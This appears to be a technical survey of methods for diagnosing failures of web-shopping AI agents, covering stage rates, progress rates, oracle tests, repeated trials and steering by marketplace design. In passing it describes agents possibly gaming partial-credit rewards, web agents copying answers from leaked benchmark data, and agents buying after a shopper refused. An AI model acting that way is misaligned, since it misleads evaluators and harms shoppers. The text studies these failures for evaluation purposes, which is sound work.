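Agent A fails in 164 episodes. In 40 of them no suitable product appears in the search results, in 40 one appears but the agent doesn't open it, in 80 it opens the product but doesn't select the right options, and in 4 it fails after selecting them. Agent B fails in 150 episodes. In 120 of them no suitable product appears, and the other 30 fail at the same later stages, with 10 at opening the product, 14 at selecting the options and 6 after that.

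So the two agents need different repairs. If A selected options as reliably as B, it would succeed in about 86 episodes instead of 36 (120 × 0.80 × 0.90), whereas perfect search would raise its successes only to 45. Raising B's shown rate to 80% would double its successes from 50 to 100. These projections assume that the rates at later steps would hold for the extra episodes, which may be optimistic if those episodes are harder.

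These counts don't show why A skips the options. A may have learned during training to skip them because it got partial credit without them, or it may be unable to match "6.76 fl oz" in the instruction to the right button. Either would give an option rate of 33%.

The evaluator can narrow this down a little by dividing the 80 lost episodes into those where A clicked a wrong option and those where it clicked none. Wrong clicks suggest that A was trying to choose the right options but failed. If A clicked no options, both explanations remain possible, and A may also never have noticed the buttons. A choice oracle is a test program with access to the hidden reward that picks the best product and options from a given set of results. It can measure how much reward A missed, but finding out why requires an experiment.

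B's poor search also has two possible causes, its queries and the search engine. The evaluator can easily check the queries by pasting the whole instruction into the search bar for each of the 120 lost episodes and looking at as many result pages as B did. If suitable products turn up in most of these episodes, B would have done better to search with the instruction than to write its own queries.

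A's 40 unopened products are worth checking in the same way, because they may have been low on the page or below sponsored listings, either of which can change what an agent visits and buys.

### Progress rates

Instead of counting stages, an evaluator can give the agent a running score for how close it has come to the goal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced such a progress rate for nine kinds of task, including WebShop. At step t it is

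r(t) = the highest value of f(s, g) over all states s reached so far,

where f measures, from 0 to 1, how well a state matches the goal g. When a task has no natural measure of similarity, f is the share of subgoals completed. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that has only taken the egg has a progress rate of 0.5.

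To check the measure, four of the researchers rated 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every task. So the measure agrees well with what its makers mean by progress, though they weren't independent judges.

Ma and colleagues argue that progress rates separate models better than success rates do. That makes sense for their hardest tasks, where many models almost never succeed and so have nearly the same success rate. On WebShop, however, success rates separated the models better. Of the 19 models they tested, 14 had progress rates between 71.7 and 76.5, while their success rates ranged from 11.6% to 39.0%.

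| Model | Progress rate on WebShop | Success rate on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.4 | 35.1 |
| Vicuna-13b-16k | 73.3 | 21.9 |
| Lemur-70b | 71.8 | 11.6 |

GPT-4 succeeded more than three times as often as Lemur-70b, although its progress rate was less than five points higher. This is probably because Ma and colleagues based the WebShop version of the progress rate on the shop's own scoring rules, which give partial credit. Both models are long out of date, but the lesson still holds: an evaluator who sees a high progress rate and a low success rate knows that the agent comes close but fails, and still has to go back to the stages to find out what it gets wrong.

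The progress rate also never falls. If an agent opens the right product with the right options, then goes back and buys something worse, its progress rate stays at 1. The progress rate therefore can't replace the final reward, but it is useful alongside it. For each episode, the evaluator can compare the highest reward the agent could have earned by clicking Buy at any point with the reward it actually earned. A large gap means that the agent had a better purchase available but did not make it.

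*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends the idea to agents that talk to a user. A language model judges whether the agent has met each subgoal, so nobody has to write matching rules for every task. The paper also reports the best progress an agent makes in k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For a shopping agent, this figure gives some indication of what it can do at its best. An agent that selects the right size in one attempt out of five can evidently read the buttons sometimes, and the average over all attempts would hide this.

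### How the denominators mislead

A component score can rise without the purchases improving. *ShopSimulator* reports how Qwen3-8B changed after training on 6,000 successful trajectories from GPT-4.1. The figures below are for the single-turn setting. The "per purchase" columns were recalculated, assuming that an episode without a purchase counts as 0.

| | Episodes with a purchase | Attributes matched, all episodes | Attributes matched, per purchase | Options matched, all episodes | Options matched, per purchase |
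|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 40.5% | 66.8% | 18.7% | 30.9% |
| After training | 94.9% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 44.2% |

The attribute score rose by 23 points, all from finishing more episodes. The average purchase matched the same share of attributes as before. The option score improved per purchase, but by much less than it did overall.

But in the recalculated columns, the purchases after training include many episodes that the untrained model had abandoned, and those may well be the harder ones. Matching 66.8% of the attributes on a harder set would be an improvement. To find out whether the model improved, an evaluator would have to compare the two versions only on instructions where both bought something.

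Scoring only the cases where an agent returned valid product pages can reverse a ranking. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems to find products on the open web and scored them on how much of each user's checklist the products satisfied. When the user named the exact product, Agent-E came last, with 19.8%. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only cases where all the links led to valid product pages, Agent-E came first, with 54.0%. It also had the highest failure rate of the eight, at 59.1%. The researchers attribute the web agents' better results in these cases to the agents checking their own progress. That may be part of the reason, but an agent that fails on most of its tasks may also be scored only on the easy ones.

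The same could be true of invented agent B. Its opened and option rates look excellent, but they cover only the 80 episodes in which its search worked. A fair comparison of A and B at the later stages would use only the episodes in which both saw a suitable product.

Step limits create a different confusion, because an agent that runs out of steps earns 0 however well it was doing. The average reward of the episodes that fall short of full reward gives a quick check:

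average reward of failures = (average reward − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

For the program that buys the first search result, the average reward of a failed episode is (0.456 − 0.096) / 0.904, or about 0.40. Li and colleagues ran the *ReAct* prompting method with LLaMA-3.3-70B on 200 WebShop instructions, with a limit of 40 steps. The average reward was 0.09 and the success rate 0.08, so failed episodes averaged about 0.01. An agent that habitually bought near matches would have received far more, so this one must have either ended most episodes without buying or bought products that received almost no reward. The first is much more likely. With Li and colleagues' own method, the same model's failed episodes averaged 0.30.

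An evaluator should therefore record why each unfinished episode ended. An agent that was still comparing products at step 40 has a different problem from one that spent 30 steps clicking a button that wasn't on the page, and the share of valid actions helps tell them apart. On WebShop, Ma and colleagues measured 98.3% valid actions for GPT-4 and 59.3% for Llama2-70b. A valid action can still be the wrong choice, however. CodeLlama-34b also reached 98.3% but succeeded in 23.5% of episodes, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4.

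Task difficulty can also distort the averages. Ma and colleagues divided their tasks into easy and hard ones by the number of conditions or subgoals. On the web tasks, which combine WebShop with another benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 25.0% on easy tasks to 14.4% on hard ones, while its progress rate rose slightly, from 49.7 to 50.4. WebShop's scoring would contribute to this, because the penalty for each missed requirement shrinks as the number of requirements grows. Comparisons between agents should use the same instructions and report results for short and long instructions separately.

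Later stages also have fewer episodes, so their rates are less certain. For invented agents A and B, the 95% confidence intervals for the option rates are 26% to 42% and 69% to 88%. These are calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth of the data, A might select the options in 4 of 12 episodes and B in 6 of 7, and the intervals would then overlap, at 14% to 61% and 49% to 97%.

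The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when every attempt fails, because it gives an interval of zero width. Li and Waldo report that SeeAct completed a complex form in 0% of eight attempts, "±0", but eight failures don't prove that it could never succeed. Wilson's method gives a range of 0% to 32% for those attempts, and 0% to 43% for SeeAct's five failures to open a product in the second task.

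### Failures that researchers have reported

Four sets of researchers describe shopping failures that fit these stages, though none of them reports stage rates as defined here.

| Source | What the agent did | Where it shows in the log | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Bought the default variant without selecting a size | Options selected | Examples only |
| Kim and colleagues | Stopped at a list of products without opening any | Opened | "Frequently", with no count |
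| Chen and colleagues | Chose a product on partial information | Few questions before the choice | Among the three most common of five error types |
| *ShopSimulator* | Bought without confirming details, or after the shopper refused | The click on Buy | Nearly 80% of errors at this action |

Li and colleagues describe a case close to what agent A does. The user asked for a volume of 6.76 fl oz, and the agent skipped the options and bought the default. In another episode, the agent passed over the right item in the first set of results for a less suitable one. In others, agents skipped the product descriptions and bought shoes or clothes without the requested "lace closure" or "water resistance". The researchers attribute the skipped size to limited reasoning about several requirements at once. That is plausible, but the log would look the same if the agent had learned that the size hardly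 mattered.

Kim and colleagues told their agents to return links to product pages, but the web agents still often stopped at a page of listings. Between 13% and 28% of the four web agents' failed links led to pages that weren't product pages, and most of the rest were dead addresses. These figures don't show how often agents stopped early, because an agent that never opened a product page could also have invented the product's address.

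The agents sometimes recognised that a product was over budget or couldn't be shipped to the user, but stopped without trying another site. They had read the page correctly, so poor reading can't explain why they stopped. They probably hadn't learned to exploit the score either, since Kim and colleagues created the checklists for their new benchmark. Agents can evidently stop early without a reward that encourages it.

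The 80% figure from *ShopSimulator* is a share of the errors at the Buy action, not of all purchases, and it combines careless buying with buying against the shopper's wishes. *ShopSimulator* derived its error types by hand from a small set of tasks, then used GPT-5 to classify Claude-4-Sonnet's failed episodes in conversations with a simulated shopper. Under the agent's prompt, the agent must get confirmation before a purchase, but if the shopper says goodbye, it must buy the most suitable product at once without confirming. Some of the hasty purchases may therefore have followed the prompt.

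The error counts from *ShopSimulator* and *ChatShop* also come only from failed episodes. If successful episodes skip the confirmation just as often, skipping it probably doesn't cause the failures. An evaluator can check this by applying the same labels to a sample of successful episodes.

Chen and colleagues come closest to explaining the haste, because they changed what the agent had to do before choosing. They cut each WebShop instruction down to a product type and a price limit, and let the agent ask a simulated shopper up to five questions. The average rewards, multiplied by 100, were:

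| Setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, no questions allowed | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Short instruction, agent decides whether to ask | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Short instruction, agent must use all five questions | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| Full instruction, no questions allowed | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Allowing the agents to ask questions made almost no difference to their scores, even though the prompt told them to continue until only one product clearly matched. When the researchers forced them to ask, the scores rose by 13 points or more. The agents could therefore use the answers, but a log of their unforced episodes would not have shown this.

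## Testing whether the agent could have bought the right product

A log may show that an agent opened the right product and bought it in the wrong size, but not whether the agent could have selected the right size. Whether the mistake counts as proxy-seeking depends on that ability. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that fails consistently may have the goal but lack the capability. To test for the capability, an evaluator can take over one part of the task, leave the rest to the agent, and measure how much the purchases improve.

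### The choice oracle

In 2022, Yao and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, using a choice oracle, a program that can see the hidden reward. Given a search query, the oracle tries every combination of options for every product in the results and buys whichever earns the highest reward. One episode takes it hundreds or thousands of steps, compared with an average of 11.3 for human experts and 4.5 for the best-scoring trained agent.

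The oracle doesn't write queries, so the researchers supplied four kinds for each of the 500 test instructions:

| Query | Oracle's task score | Oracle's success rate | Success rate without the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 94.9 | 85.4% | 9.6% (first-result program) |
| Top query from the trained BART model | 94.5 | 84.2% | 28.7% (best-scoring trained agent) |
| Human expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% | |
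| Human expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |

With the raw instruction as the query, the oracle's choices alone raised success from 9.6% to 85.4%. With the experts' last query, they raised it from 59.6% to 87.8%. The query made much less difference when the oracle chose, with only 3.6 points between the best and the worst. The experts' first and last queries are bound to give similar results, because the experts searched only once in about three quarters of their episodes. But the query also made little difference in a separate test, where Yao and colleagues replaced an agent's trained query writer with the plain instruction and its success rate fell by only about 3 points.

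By these figures, the trained agent failed in about 71 of every 100 episodes. In about 16 of the 100, the search results contained no product that could earn the full reward, so about 55 failures happened after the search. This breakdown is approximate because the agent picked from BART's ten best queries and didn't always use the top one. Still, choosing from the results was clearly a bigger problem than searching for the agents of 2022.

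"Choosing" here includes turning to the next page of results. If a suitable product is ranked fourteenth and the agent never leaves the first page, the oracle experiment counts this as a failure of choice, while the stage rates count the product as never shown.

### Limits of the oracle result

The oracle's success rate is a ceiling that no real shopper should be expected to reach. If the scoring program doesn't accept a synonym, the oracle can avoid that listing and buy one with the exact phrase, but a shopper can't know which wording counts. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents that manage a shop's inventory, makes a related objection. When an agent does worse than an oracle with privileged information, the gap doesn't show whether the agent didn't know the right action or knew it but didn't take it. Separating the two requires a reference program that has only the information the agent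 has. In WebShop, the human experts come closest to this, although they used ordinary web pages and the agents saw simplified text. Their 59.6% success rate is therefore a better guide than the oracle's 87.8% to what a careful shopper could achieve.

The experiment also can't show where current agents go wrong, because the gap below 85.4% depends on the agent and nobody appears to have published a repeat with a current model. The 85.4% itself still holds for the original catalogue, search engine and scoring rules. An evaluator can repeat the experiment by giving the oracle the queries that a current agent wrote.

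Newer shopping benchmarks suggest that both skills still matter. In *WebMall* (2025), which covers several simulated shops, GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model both did worse at finding the cheapest offer than at finding a specified product. When the request was vague, GPT-5.4 completed at most 64% of tasks. *DeepShop* (2025) reports that agents often searched with overly specific queries and didn't try broader ones when those failed.

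In other tasks, search can be the main obstacle. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reverses the oracle experiment by supplying the search results and leaving the reasoning to the model. On difficult research questions, GPT-4.1 was right 14.58% of the time with a keyword search engine and 93.49% of the time with all the relevant documents supplied.

A similar test in WebShop needs more care. Yao and colleagues note that searching for the target's full name almost always puts it first, so the agent doesn't have to choose between products. An evaluator who supplies a results page should place a suitable product at a random position among near matches. Otherwise an agent that always buys the first result would pass.

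### Giving the agent part of the task

WebShop episodes can be restarted partway through. *SERO* (2026), a training method, restores a failed episode to an earlier page, including the navigation history and any selected options. A rule-based program that knows the target then completes the purchase using the ordinary buttons. In a capability test, the agent being tested would complete the purchase instead.

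The table shows how to interpret the results of six such tests. These interpretations follow from the definitions of incompetence and proxy-seeking. Most of the evidence for the methods comes from domains other than shopping.

| Test | Result that favours incompetence | Result that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the agent on the right product page and ask only for the options | It still selects the wrong ones | It selects the right ones, but skips them in whole episodes |
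| Give it a results page that contains a suitable product | It still opens or buys a near match | It finds the suitable product |
| Remove the step limit, and tell the agent | It wanders, or buys the same wrong items | It compares more products and buys better |
| Repeat the same task | No attempt succeeds, or successes are no more common than guessing would give | It succeeds well above the rate of guessing |
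| Raise the reasoning effort | Purchases don't improve | Purchases improve with no new instructions |
| Ask for a comparison without a purchase | It ranks the products wrongly | It ranks them correctly, then buys a worse one |

The invented agent A lost more episodes at the options stage than at any other, so the product-page test would be the natural place to start.

To test whether an agent could have bought the right product, the agent itself must complete the remaining steps. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) replaced single actions in WebShop episodes that small open models had failed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent, they chose the replacement either by how well it worked when that agent finished the episode or by how well it worked when a 14-billion-parameter model did. Choosing by the larger model's runs lowered the smaller agent's average reward by 0.07, almost half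 the gain from careful selection. So a stronger model's success from a given page shows that the task is solvable from there, but not that the tested agent could solve it.

Liao and Liang also reran each episode with the original action left in place, because a failed attempt may succeed the second time. On τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the original action succeeded in half of the reruns. A shopping evaluator needs the same baseline and should run the agent several times from the restored page without any help.

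### Skills the agent has but doesn't use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned tests of separate steps into a measure of how fully an agent uses its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

The "full use" result is an estimate, made by testing each skill separately and simulating an agent that applies all of them. A value of 1 means the agent did as well as its skills allow, even if it failed at the task.

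In a shopping example with invented numbers, an agent asked only to search brings up a suitable product 80% of the time. When the results page contains a suitable product, the agent opens it 90% of the time, and on the right product page it selects the options and buys correctly 85% of the time. If it fully used these skills, it should succeed in 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 61% of whole episodes. If it succeeds in 34%, and random clicking almost never succeeds, its goal-directedness is about 0.34 / 0.61 = 0.56.

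In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times in this task than when it only had to estimate the block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. This seems similar to a shopping agent buying a product after looking only once.

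If a model has a skill but doesn't use it, incompetence is a less likely explanation for its mistake, but that doesn't show it was exploiting a score. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training models to keep their output short and finish promptly could conflict with careful work, so the shop's reward may not have caused the haste. Prompting the models to "really go for it" improved their performance but didn't close the gap. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

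Testing a step separately makes it easier, because a question like "Which size did the user want?" reminds the agent of a requirement it may have forgotten. An evaluator can measure the effect of this reminder by restoring the product page twice, once with the original prompt and once with the question. If the agent selects the right size only after the question, it can match a size to a button but doesn't reliably remember to do so.

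Asking the agent to compare products without buying one has a similar weakness, because models don't always act on correct reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 paper on this "knowing-doing gap", tested a model on a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. The model's reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often didn't follow that reasoning when choosing. In a similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those. A shopping agent that ranks two lamps correctly and buys the worse one may therefore be failing to act on its reasoning, not seeking partial credit.

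### Repeating the same task

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent buys the right product in 2 of 10 attempts at one instruction, an average success rate of 20%. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 56 contain no success, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. Its pass^5 is 0.

The two measures can differ greatly even for strong agents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5-based agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a large gap like this as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration.

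The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In *Bank-World* (2026), two models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while Opus solved 17 at least once and 6 on all eight. A bank would probably prefer Opus, even though Gemini could do slightly more of the tasks.

An occasional success may be luck. If a product comes in four sizes and the agent picks one at random each time, it will pick the right size at least once in five attempts 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). An evaluator should compare the agent with random guessing, or use instructions that guessing would rarely satisfy. Pass@k also relies on the scoring program to identify the successful attempt, and the agent may not be able to tell which of its five purchases was correct.

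An agent that fails repeatedly may still be able to buy the right product, since a few attempts can easily all fail when its success rate is low. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after more training.

Results may also vary because the instruction is unclear. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the scoring program required, without giving away the solution. The GPT-5 agent's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. In WebShop, an evaluator could add the hidden attributes to the instruction. If success rises sharply, the agent was able to find and buy the right product but had been guessing which attributes counted towards the score.

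### Better prompts and a second look

The software around a model, like a poor prompt, can keep it from completing tasks it is able to do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with more. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five agent programs, all using GPT-4o, on 300 coding problems. The best program solved 147 problems, and the five together solved 184. Only 52 problems were solved by all five. Some of the 37 extra solutions may come from having more attempts, which repeated runs of the best program would have shown.

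Too much help can lead the evaluator to overestimate what the agent could have done on its own. If a prompt explains how to convert fluid ounces and reminds the agent to check every option, a correct purchase shows only that the agent can follow those instructions. The evaluator should start by giving the agent more reasoning time or a general request to take care, add specific hints only if those fail, and report the least help that worked.

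An evaluator can test an agent that buys too early by asking it to reconsider. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) did this with a web agent after it declared its task complete. Success rose in most areas of WebArena, although repeated prompting sometimes led the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In WebShop, the evaluator would have to intercept the first click on Buy. If the agent then goes back and selects the missing size, it had the skill and didn't use it. The evaluator should also interrupt correct purchases and count how many the agent changes to wrong ones.

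Removing the step limit is unlikely to help an agent that stops before reaching it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failed check or missing requirement. Removing the limit is more useful for shopping agents whose episodes often end without a purchase.

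Successful runs need checking as well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web agents that were supposed to research answers but copied them from the benchmark's data, which they had found online. An agent with open web access could do the same with WebShop's data, and its purchases would then be weak evidence of its ability to compare products.

### The same mistake or a different one each time

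Repeated attempts also show whether an agent makes the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It associates bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with erratic failure. Across exam questions and coding tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

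Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a flaw in the measure. For multiple-choice questions, the share of error due to variance is roughly

(1 − share of attempts with the most common answer) / (1 − share of attempts with the right answer).

A model that is right in eight of nine attempts gets the maximum score of 1, as if it were completely erratic, while one that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine attempts gets 0.125. More accurate models can therefore appear less consistent even when they are not. This undermines the claim that larger models fail more erratically on hard multiple-choice questions. The coding results are less affected by this problem because Hägele and colleagues calculated them from the unit tests that each attempt passed.

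A shopping evaluator can use a simpler figure, the share of failed attempts at an instruction that ended with the most common wrong purchase. A high share doesn't establish that the agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that can't convert fluid ounces may also buy the same wrong bottle every time. WebShop makes repetition more likely by returning the same list for the same query.

Proxy-seeking, however, can look erratic. If ten near matches all earn a reward of 0.75, an agent that pursues only the reward has no reason to prefer one of them. Graham and colleagues call this indifference and note that it can make a coherent model give varying answers. The evaluator should therefore record the agent's routine as well as its purchases, because an agent that buys eight different lamps in eight attempts may still shop the same way each time, buying after one search without selecting an option.

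Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious scoring flaws. When an objective is flawed, they expect bias from that flaw to dominate as models become more capable. If they are right, a strong agent trained on WebShop's reward should fail mostly by buying products that the reward formula scores too highly. If the agent repeatedly bought the first listing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the page layout could produce the same pattern however often the evaluator reran the task.

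## Testing whether the shop's presentation caused the purchase

To test whether a shop's presentation caused a purchase, an evaluator must change the presentation and nothing else. The agent receives the same request in two versions of the shop, which have the same catalogue and the same best product but differ in ranking, promotions or when prices appear. The plain version is the matched control. If the agent buys the best product in the plain version and a worse one in the other, it was able to do the task, and the presentation caused the worse purchase.

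### Nine marketplaces with and without steering

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research ran this test on agents that use websites through a browser. The researchers built nine simulated marketplaces, each modelled on a real platform. These include a general shop, a grocery service, a sneaker resale site and a short-term lodging site.

Each request sets requirements, such as a laptop under 1,000 dollars, and asks for the best product on one or more attributes, such as the lightest. Exactly one product in each catalogue meets every requirement and is best on every attribute the user mentions. The main measure is the optimal purchase rate, R, the share of episodes in which the agent buys that product, with near matches counted as failures.

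The steered version turns on eight mechanisms that real marketplaces use, including sponsored slots, biased ranking and low-stock notices. They promote products that the researchers picked at random, never including the best one. None of the mechanisms involves a false statement, and the agent can still find every relevant fact before it pays. The effect of the presentation is

Δ = R(control) − R(steered).

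Δ can't exceed the control rate. An agent that succeeds in 10% of control episodes can lose at most 10 percentage points, so a small Δ may mean that the agent resists steering or that it rarely succeeds even without it. An evaluator should always report the success rates in both conditions.

The main test had 52 tasks, with about 70 products each. Models from five families attempted each version of every task three times. Together they bought the best product in 78.6% of control episodes and 17.3% of steered ones, a drop (Δ) of 61.3 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, at low reasoning effort, had the smallest drop, from 91.0% to 53.8%, and the largest drop was 78.9 points.

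Each task had six promoted products. Agents bought one of the six in 1.3% of control episodes and 62.8% of steered ones, and those steered purchases made up about three quarters of the steered failures. If the agents had bought at random, the six would have accounted for less than 9% of purchases, so the failures show that the agents were not just confused by a busier page.

This second count also helps distinguish steering from incompetence. In the general shop, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, both had a 0% optimal purchase rate under steering. But GPT-5 bought a promoted product in 91.7% of episodes, while Luna did so in only 13.3% and hardly ever bought anything that met the user's preferences. Li, Epperson and colleagues conclude that Luna failed for reasons unrelated to steering. A low control rate would confirm this.

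Five tasks used much larger catalogues, each with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol, now at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of control episodes and in none of the 50 steered ones. This shows that an agent that usually finds the best product can fail every time when the shop is arranged differently, but five tasks in one simulated shop are too few to estimate how large the drop would be elsewhere.

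Steering all eight ways at once is a stress test, as the researchers say, and it doesn't measure how often agents fail on real platforms.

### One change at a time

Li, Epperson and colleagues also switched on each mechanism separately in the general shop. GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort attempted 20 tasks three times under each condition.

| Mechanism switched on | Best product bought, out of 60 |
|---|---|
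| None | 60 |
| Sponsored slots near the top of the results | 38 |
| Ranking that puts promoted products first | 45 |
| Part of the price appears only on the product page | 50 |
| Preselected add-ons and bundles | 54 |
| Discount badges and reference prices | 56 |
| Extra steps to reach other products | 57 |
| Trust badges and prominent reviews | 58 |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 59 |
| All eight | 31 |

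The researchers conclude that every mechanism reduces good purchases on its own, but the evidence is weak for the four with the smallest effects. With low-stock notices, the agents made one fewer good purchase out of 60. Even with the four failures for discount badges, chance alone would put all of them on one side of the comparison about 12% of the time. The effects of sponsored slots and ranking are far too large for chance to explain.

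The drops from the individual mechanisms add up to 105 points, but all eight together cause a drop of only 48.3 points, so they seem to act largely through the same weaknesses. This suggests testing the order of the results first when the evaluation budget is limited.

A narrower experiment moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. The agent visited the product's page in all 60 episodes, up from 45 of 60, and bought it in 48, up from none. Greater visibility alone can't explain the purchases, because the agent never bought the product in the 45 episodes when it visited the page from the normal place, so 15 more visits should have led to few purchases or none. The new placement must have changed how the agent judged the product, or how many alternatives it looked at before deciding.

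In the delayed-price test, the results page showed the true price of a basic configuration, but the price of the configuration the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-sized model, made 35 bad purchases in 60 episodes, all of the product with the delayed price. GPT-5.6-Sol made 10 in 60, so a better model can avoid some of these bad purchases.

The researchers also recorded 23 failures in which an agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact, most often the price. These came from 19 combinations of model, task and shop version. Another attempt succeeded in 13 of those combinations, so the skill wasn't entirely missing. Kim and colleagues report similar mistakes on the open web, where agents misread product details because of promotional material elsewhere on the page.

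A presentation effect can come from the request as well as the shop. On the large-catalogue tasks, Li, Epperson and colleagues reversed the order of two preferences, A and B, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, without changing the products. The request gave neither preference priority. Of the products they inspected, the agents bought the one that was best on A in 45 of 50 episodes when A came first, and the one that was best on B in 41 of 50 when B came first. The agents also wrote in their explanations that the user cared more about whichever preference came first. An evaluator who compares two shops should therefore keep the wording of the request fixed, and ideally repeat the comparison with the preferences reversed.

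### A habit of stopping early

In all 50 steered episodes with the large catalogue, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Li, Epperson and colleagues call this premature search closure. The agents often said they had searched enough, even in successful episodes, so saying so is poor evidence that the search was sufficient.

Each episode had a budget of 250 steps and no time limit. No episode reached 250 steps, so the budget didn't cut any of them short.

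Buying after comparing a few acceptable options is sensible when the first results are a fair sample of the catalogue, but it can miss the best product when somebody else chooses what appears first. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 products meet a user's requirements and an agent compares the first five it finds. If the order is random, the best product is among them 25% of the time. If the platform puts five other products first, the chance is zero, even though the agent shops in the same way.

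In the large catalogues, the best product was never on the first page of the default order, so the agent had to turn pages, filter or re-sort to find it. It did so in 90% of control episodes, so its habit can't be simply to look at one page and buy. Something about the steered first page must have made the same agent stop there. The page may have shown enough acceptable products for the agent to stop searching, but the purchase rates can't distinguish this explanation from trust in prominent listings. An evaluator could test it by filling the first page with acceptable products that carry no labels, then with unacceptable ones, and recording where the agent stops.

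With about 70 products per task, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its optimal purchase rate under steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 improved at medium effort but no further at high effort. With 2,112 products, high effort wasn't enough, but a program that makes the agent justify its search before it buys recovered most of Sol's lost optimal purchases. This also suggests that the main fault was stopping the search too early.

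In these tasks, a habit of stopping early is enough to explain why an agent buys a clearly worse product after one page when it could have found the right one. Such a purchase looks like proxy-seeking, but the near match earned nothing on the main measure.

### Randomised experiments on position and labels

The sponsored slot changed both the product's place on the page and the label beside it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues separated the two in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed agents pages with eight products in two rows of four, and generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. Each version had a random arrangement, random labels and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. Because products were placed at random, their quality couldn't explain the advantage of the best place.

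They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a utility U(j), a score that adds up the effects of position, labels, price and so on, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(agent chooses j) = exp(U(j)) / sum of exp(U(k)) over all eight products.

A change that adds β to a product's utility multiplies its odds of selection by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. If the agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the label raises that to about 24%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes. The first row uses the published coefficients, and the other rows are figures reported by Allouah and colleagues.

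| Change to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced purchases when position stayed the same. So agents in *CAVEAT* probably bought the inferior product in the sponsored slot because the slot was near the top, not because of the label. This is an inference across different models and shops, and an evaluator could check it directly by moving the product without labelling it.

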